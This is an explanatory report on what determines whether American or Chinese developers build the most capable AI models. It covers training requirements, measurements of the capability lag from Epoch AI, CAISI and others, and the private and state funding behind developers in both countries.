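# What decides whether the United States or China builds the most capable AI models, and how to forecast it

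## What a leading AI model requires and who builds them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. The leading ones are large language models, which are programs that use patterns learned from enormous amounts of training data to produce text and computer code and, increasingly, to operate other software. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. The American companies have been ahead throughout 2026, but observers disagree about how large their lead is and whether it will last.

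A model can fall behind the frontier without changing, because the definition depends on the date. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. By September it ranked ninth because American companies had released stronger models, The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Comparisons between the two countries are therefore often stated as a lag, the time between a leading model first reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching it. Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, put the Chinese lag at several months or more.

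### From money to release

To build such a model from scratch, a developer first needs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. It must find much of this money before it has a product to sell. Large technology companies can use income from advertising and their other existing businesses. Young companies turn to investors. Moonshot, whose backers include the Chinese internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, was seeking $2 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026).

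Much of the money goes on computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips that perform many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Time that compute is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress (Nikita Ostrovsky, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, 2026).

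A developer can buy chips or rent time on chips in another company's data centre, which may be in another country. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, rents a lot of chip time. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described the company as a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google.

The chips also need electricity. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington research institute Brookings, that companies now measure a data centre by the power going into it, in megawatts or gigawatts, rather than by its number of chips. He added that new power supplies in the United States wait a long time to connect to the grid, while China has more spare capacity and is building faster.

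To prepare the training data, workers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form that a model can process. The developer then starts pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model is a network of connections with adjustable strengths, called parameters or weights. For text, the training program has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. A run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

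The number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model is its training compute, which researchers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two developers can use the same number of operations and end up with models of different quality. Algorithmic efficiency is the term for how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and multiplying the two gives effective compute:

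effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Kimi K3 shows how a design change enters this equation. Many of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are in 896 separate blocks called experts, and it activates only 16 at a time, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. Moonshot AI, which built the model, estimates in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that this and other changes made it about 2.5 times as efficient as the earlier Kimi K2. If that is right, 10,000 chips using the new methods provide as much effective compute as 25,000 of the same chips using the old ones for the same time.

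Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs refinement for practical use. Developers refine it through post-training, a set of later stages that shape how the model performs tasks. They may train it further on examples from one field, such as radiology. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Post-training takes less compute than pretraining and more labour, although developers now replace some of that labour with artificially generated data.

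The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model generate a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. A chip shortage therefore hurts a developer both during and after pretraining.

Distillation is a cheaper way to do part of this work. It trains a weaker model to imitate a more capable one by learning from its outputs, so it mainly requires access to somebody else's model. Distillation can help a follower catch up, but it cannot directly push the frontier forward because it needs an existing model to imitate.

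Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and releases it. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and customers use the model through a website or a paid connection to their own software. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Edelman, in the Brookings podcast, compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how much open-weight developers share, because they can publish the weights without publishing their training data. In either case, somebody has to supply chips and power every time a person uses the model.

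Governments can step in at this stage too. Business Standard reported that the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns about a month before Kimi K3 appeared.

### The main developers

Five companies make most of the leading American models. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to the general public. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Claude Fable 5. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it said that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were still ahead. Google makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for its Llama models. Elon Musk's xAI, which some news coverage now calls SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

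Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was little known abroad until it released its R1 model in January 2025. It previewed a successor line, V4, in April 2026. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series and released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. These three companies are young and do little besides AI. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, are large internet businesses with other income to draw on. The delivery company Meituan and the Hong Kong-listed developer MiniMax also build very large models.

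Most of the top American models are closed, and many of the top Chinese ones are open-weight. Chan attributes the difference largely to commercial incentives. American companies earn far more from selling access directly, so they have less reason to give strong models away. Chinese companies have gained cost-conscious users around the world by offering free models. But Llama, an American model, was once the industry standard among open models, and Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all publish some open-weight models alongside their commercial products.

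In practice, public rankings of the most capable models include only those that people outside the companies that built them can test. Companies also use unreleased models internally, and outsiders know little about these.

### Three questions inside the word "race"

American officials often describe AI development as a race with China. Chan and Edelman both reject the word as too simple in the Brookings podcast. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that people disagree about whether the two sides are racing towards AI throughout the economy, robots, or a machine with human-like general intelligence. There are at least three separate questions: who builds the most capable model, who uses AI most widely, and who gains military or economic power from it.

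The country with the most capable models may not have the most widely used ones. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, even though they trail in overall performance. Using a technology widely doesn't necessarily give a country power either. Edelman recalls that the United States rolled out 5G mobile networks on a large scale, but its security officials still worried because the country relied on hardware made elsewhere.

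The two governments also emphasize different goals. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and he describes China as running several AI races at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, said its chip controls aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

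This report is about who builds the most capable model. The spread of AI through an economy affects that mainly through money, because paying customers help finance the next model. Edelman thinks this spread matters more for national strategy than who comes first. He may be right, but that is a judgement about the value of a lead and doesn't settle who will have it.

### Innovation, funding and policy

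People usually explain which country leads by pointing to innovation, funding or policy. These overlap, so each needs a fixed definition. Innovation covers researchers, their working culture and the algorithms they devise. Funding is the money that pays for chips, power, data and salaries, whether it comes from investors, a company's other businesses or a state. Policy covers government rules and plans, including export controls and industrial policy. Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods or services abroad, in this case advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing. Through industrial policy, a state steers companies towards a goal such as a domestic chip industry. A state subsidy counts as funding, even though the plan behind it is policy.

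Suppose a Chinese developer produces a weaker model than an American rival. If it had the same number of equally good chips but got less out of them, the gap is due to innovation. If the chips were on sale but it could not afford them, the gap is due to funding. If it had the money but no supplier could get a licence to sell to it, the gap is due to policy.

People close to the matter disagree about which of these cases applies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. Chan argues that Chinese developers, especially startups, lack both chips and capital. Liang was speaking only for his own company, so he and Chan could both be right if DeepSeek was unusually well funded.

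The causes also affect one another. Chan argues that the chip shortage, partly a result of American policy, pushed Chinese researchers to work harder on efficiency, so a policy meant to slow them also encouraged innovation. Private investment and government policy both matter in each country, so the summary of the Brookings podcast oversimplifies when it attributes American AI to private investment and Chinese AI to state planning. Moonshot's backers include two of China's largest private technology companies, and few governments have intervened in the field as forcefully as the American one. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, argued in 2022 for keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, in a speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).

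Five dates mark the course of the contest so far:

- **7 October 2022:** The United States released controls on exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later extended.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1, a model that was more cost-effective than similar American ones and whose success shook stock markets around the world.
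- **July 2026:** Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and by 28 July it had published the weights, as the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported in 36氪's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026).
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, starting with a limited set of organisations.
- **19 November 2026:** A new American rule took effect, the date given in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries without a licence.

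## How far apart American and Chinese models are

In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were roughly half a year behind the best American ones in general capability, according to organisations that measure the gap in months. Analysts who measure it in percentages have put it as low as 3%, and Stanford University's AI Index has called it "effectively closed". These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in test scores can represent many months of progress.

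Nearly all the measurements start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be solving competition math problems, fixing bugs in real software, or breaking into computer systems.

### The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Combining benchmarks helps because each one is useful for only a few years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so past models should not all be judged on a single set of benchmarks.

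Epoch AI measures the lag for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese model available that day and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. In data that run to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

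A newer set of scores, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, allows the same calculation for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI launched that model on 16 July, and it scored 157.3. An American model first passed that score on 5 March, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised the American frontier from 156.2 to 158.6, so Kimi K3 arrived 4.4 months behind. The day before Kimi K3's launch, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. No Chinese model in the data had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, so the lag had grown to 5.9 months.

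The lag drops suddenly when a Chinese company releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. A lag measured in launch week will therefore usually look shorter than is typical. The lag also depends on small differences in score. GPT-5.4 Pro is only 1.2 points above Kimi K3, and if the difference had been under one point, the rule would have treated them as equals and the September lag would have been 4.3 months. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the American scores held fixed, the lag is 6.8 months at the low end of that interval and 4.3 months at the high end.

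In the summer of 2026, the American lead came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made all eight models that scored higher than Kimi K3 in the list on 1 September. Kimi K3 was level with Google's best listed model and slightly above the best from Meta and xAI, although these differences are within the margin of error.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI also compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This is close to a comparison of the two countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The open models were 8 points lower on average. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a simple conversion gives:

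8 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.57 years, or about 6.9 months

Yet Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from its rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

Epoch measures the uncertainty in ECI scores by drawing random samples from its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculating every model's score from each sample. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts the open model as having caught up, even if its best estimate is lower than the closed model's.

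For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, has a best estimate of 151.6 in this dataset, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. But if Kimi K2.6 scored higher in 5% of the samples, Epoch would treat the two as level and start counting the lag only when a clearly better American model appeared.

When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The conversion gives 6.9 months because it assumes the frontier rises smoothly, whereas it jumps with each release. Six months is the better central estimate, and four is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

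### The American government's measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, was about eight months behind the frontier. Overall, the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

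CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Developers could not easily prepare for two of the benchmarks. One is PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen. The last column below shows how far DeepSeek scored below GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, as a percentage of GPT-5.5's score.

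| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6% |
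| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0% |

To combine such results, CAISI borrows item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sit papers of different difficulty. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

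p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triple the odds:

ratio of odds = 3^(difference in points / 200)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

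DeepSeek's own results had suggested a much smaller gap, placing V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good reason to trust its figure more. Epoch's September scores, from a different mix of tests, also put V4 Pro just below GPT-5.

In July 2026 CAISI evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had come out on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months. The results varied a lot by field:

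- **Mathematics:** GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on all three tests, about the same as the American models. On one it scored 98% against 95% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
- **Science:** It scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the American models, but 75% on FrontierScience, where they scored between 79% and 83%.
- **Software engineering:** It scored 75% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On the private PortBench it scored 42%, against 78%.
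- **Cyber:** It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is a lag of about four months. On ExploitBench, which has a model build working attacks from known software flaws, it scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

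Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had similar strengths and weaknesses when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%.

CAISI isn't a neutral party, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but Epoch's similar result makes serious bias unlikely. Scores also depend on test conditions. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

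A larger problem is that the eight-month figure is based on V4 Pro alone, which makes it better evidence of DeepSeek's lag than of China's. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, nearly two points higher. Under Epoch's one-point rule, China's lag on the day V4 Pro launched was 5.2 months if measured by Kimi K2.6 and 6.5 months if measured by V4 Pro.

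The change in the gap from eight months in May to six in July does not prove that China was catching up. The July results covered four fields and left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest.

### Separate estimates for hacking skills

Other organisations have measured the cyber gap, and readers can easily mistake their figures for estimates of the overall gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and like the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the ranges, so AISI put the lag at four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests, earlier open-weight models had lagged by six to 10 months. The longer lag on the ranges fits CAISI's results, in which Chinese models also did worst on long, practical jobs.

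GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presented this as a "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the figure comes from a version of the ECI that covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't measure the general gap.

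### Why percentages make the gap look smaller

Stanford's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7% and called the gap "effectively closed." The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that the phrase refers to the gap in benchmark percentages, not in time.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has followed a similar measure through the year. The Chinese shortfall had averaged 10 to 15% over the preceding 12 months, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, Inc. Russia reported. That figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 in the September ranking of a benchmark collection named LiveBench, with Anthropic's best model at 83.4:

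(83.4 − 81.1) / 83.4 = 2.8%

The arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence of how long the difference took to build up. Many tests are nearly saturated, meaning the best models already get almost everything right and have little room to pull ahead. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 460 points apart on CAISI's scale. At that distance, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time on an easy task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95% of the time. On a hard task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time. The same difference in capability produces a difference in scores about 10 times as large on the hard task as on the easy one.

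The measured gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro's shortfall against GPT-5.5 ranged from zero on one mathematics test to 55% on the cyber test, and averaged 2% across the three mathematics tests. Comparing only each country's best model also leaves out the rest of the field. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, and only two other Chinese models were in the top 15.

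Developers can also tune models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says benchmark results directly affect the share prices of listed AI developers such as Z.ai and help them keep raising capital. It adds that subtle tuning is common across the industry and that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Chinese developers may do more of this tuning than American ones. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimize more for public ones.

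However, a weak score on private tests doesn't prove that a model was tuned to the public ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, scored 32% on the cyber benchmark, 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Perhaps weaker models from any country do relatively well on short questions and poorly on long jobs. Tuning probably explains some of the gap between public and private results, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

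The estimates in months deserve more weight in judging who builds the most capable model, because they account for how hard the tasks are and don't shrink as scores approach a test's maximum. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, although people keep describing China as catching up.

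The percentages do show that LiveBench's users would notice little difference between its sixth-ranked model and its first on the tasks it covers. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other practical tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A model can therefore be months behind the leader and still be good enough for much paid work.

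### From three points to 13 in a month

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several evaluations into one score, the Intelligence Index. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60, level with Kimi K3 and three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late September, GLM-5.3 trailed the leader by 13 points, but by then Artificial Analysis had changed the index and American companies had released stronger models.

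| Date in 2026 | Index version | Leader | Leader's score | GLM-5.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Before 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 45 | 8 |
| Late September | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 45 | 13 |

The leaders' September scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) and its page about Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3's score comes from a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited later that month, which SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). In the table, this score is assumed to have been the same on 7 September.

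GLM-5.3's score fell by 15 points because the index changed. The leaders' scores fell too, so the drop doesn't measure how far GLM-5.3 is behind them.

The gap widened from eight points to 13 entirely because of the release of Claude Opus 5.5, since the index version stayed the same. It widened from three to eight both because the index moved to version 4.3 and because Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra launched in the first days of September. Scoring the old leader, Claude Opus 5, on version 4.3 would separate these two effects. If it scored 50, for example, it would lead GLM-5.3 by five points instead of three, so the new version would explain two of the 10 extra points and the American releases eight. Whatever its real score, American releases explain at least five of the 10, because Claude Opus 5.5 added five and the September releases could not have lowered the top score.

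By late November the gap had grown again. Tom's Hardware gave Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, a score of 65, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between them. In the summer, Kimi K3 had matched Google's and Meta's best models on the ECI, but that is a different index, which may explain some of the change.

The 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with the 13 points in September either. Tom's Hardware says that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in recent weeks and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it had added, including one that measures how often a model invents facts. To turn the 18 points into months, an analyst would need to know when an American model first reached 47 on the same version of the index. The article says the lag could grow to nine months, but that forecast depends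 partly on whether American companies can prevent distillation. It also cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September.

### Models that the public cannot use

All these lags depend on release dates, and companies often have a model for some time before they release it. In one publicly known case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations that defend software against attack, as Fasano and colleagues explain. CAISI tested it and found it much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks. Epoch's September list has no score for it, so ECI lags leave it out.

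A simple correction shows how much this could matter:

actual lag = public lag + time the American developer held its model back − time the Chinese developer held its model back

Suppose an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits one month. A public lag of six months would then mean an actual lag of nine months. If both companies wait equally long, the public lag equals the actual lag.

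Outsiders rarely know how long American or Chinese developers wait before releasing a model. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese developers hold models back too. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk. But most leading Chinese companies win users by giving their models away, so they have less reason to wait. The American lead is therefore probably somewhat longer when unreleased models are counted.

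## Private investment and state funding

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. This 23-to-one ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out investments by Chinese government funds and what large companies in both countries spend from their own income. With rough allowances for these, American companies still outspend Chinese ones by about 10 to one.

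### How American laboratories pay for training

The Stanford figure covers private financing rounds, such as venture capital deals, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Between 2013 and 2024, American companies received only about four times as much as Chinese ones. In 2025, American investment grew by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%. The difference is largest in generative AI, which includes language models, where American companies received $163.6 billion and Chinese companies $1.5 billion.

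A few companies receive much of this money. The $40 billion round that OpenAI announced in March 2025 equaled 14% of the American total for the year. In 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

Customers have become another large source of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's figure is less certain, because press reports have it rising suspiciously fast, from more than $40 billion in mid-August to near $70 billion in late September.

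A successful model makes the next one easier to finance, because a laboratory can spend some of the revenue left after paying for the chips and power that serve its customers on developing that next model. If a company earned $65 billion a year and spent half of it on serving customers and a fifth on salaries, marketing and other costs (both proportions are invented), it would have $19.5 billion left for training and experiments. That is more than any Chinese startup has raised in a single round. American laboratories are still raising large sums because their revenue doesn't yet cover everything they want to build.

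### The spending of the largest American companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres where American developers train and run their models. Their capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment, is larger than all the private investment in Stanford's count. In late October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had expected about $640 billion.

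| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this is for AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion went to its cloud business, AWS. An analyst also can't simply add these plans to the private investment figures, because that would count some money twice. For example, a laboratory may use its investors' money to rent computing power from Microsoft, which then spends the rent on more data centres.

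The four companies used to pay for expansion out of profits, which are still very large. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter, about half of it from search. But it spent $9.1 billion more cash than its business generated, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), and raised $28.7 billion by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling shares. Amazon and Meta also spent more than they generated. Over 12 months, the cash all four had left after capital spending fell from $209 billion to $62 billion.

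Lenders have covered part of the difference. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the big cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. The American funding advantage therefore depends more than it did a year ago on investors staying optimistic about AI. Alphabet's shares fell about 11% within hours of its results.

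### What Chinese companies spend and raise

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, later said the company would spend more than that. In the third quarter of 2026, the four American companies spent $53 billion about every 23 days.

ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. Tencent spent about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024. If Alibaba spreads its $53 billion evenly, the three together come to:

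$18 billion + $23 billion + $11 billion = $52 billion a year

This is about 7% of what the four American companies plan for 2026. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figures come from different years and some have probably risen since. Even twice the Chinese total would be less than Microsoft's plan alone.

Two of the younger developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising roughly $560 million and $620 million respectively. By May the stock market valued Z.ai at $55.9 billion and MiniMax at about $33 billion, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. But a company can't spend its market value, and Z.ai's listing raised about 1% of its May valuation. A high share price helps mainly by letting a company sell more shares on good terms. Both share prices have since dropped considerably, partly because early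 investors became free to sell.

Moonshot and DeepSeek have raised more than that privately:

| Round in 2026 | Amount raised | Valuation | State investors named in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, May | $2 billion | $20 billion | China Mobile |
| Moonshot, July | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | None |
| Moonshot, by October | Undisclosed | About $50 billion | None |
| DeepSeek, June | $7.4 billion | More than $50 billion | National AI fund |
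| DeepSeek, October | $15.8 billion | Undisclosed | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and others |

Moonshot originally wanted only $1 billion to $2 billion from the July round, which followed Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). By October the company had $1 billion in annualised revenue, up from $300 million in June, and expected $2 billion by December. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reported that it also planned to raise up to $5 billion by listing there. Its revenue is growing very fast, but from a level about one sixty-fifth of Anthropic's.

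DeepSeek doubled its second funding round while it was still raising it. One reason was that Nvidia chip prices in China rose by about a quarter in four months, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, which summarised The Information's reporting. Another was the fear that investors might soon lose their enthusiasm for AI. DeepSeek's two rounds total about $23 billion, an eighth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in their two 2026 rounds.

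These deals have already made the Stanford figure out of date. The four rounds in the table with known amounts total $28.7 billion, more than twice what all Chinese AI companies received from private investors in 2025. Some of the $28.7 billion is state money, and about $3 billion came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

A low budget doesn't always mean that a company lacked money. A China-based consultant quoted by Outlook Business argued that DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets if it can't buy the best American chips. This is at most part of the explanation, because DeepSeek doubled its fundraising when chips became more expensive, and the higher price would not have mattered if it couldn't buy any.

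### Price cuts and losses

Chinese developers earn little partly because they charge little. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own models by 97%, and other large companies followed. Discounting has continued. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent in 2026, which left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 11 times as expensive for input text and 35 times as expensive for output text.

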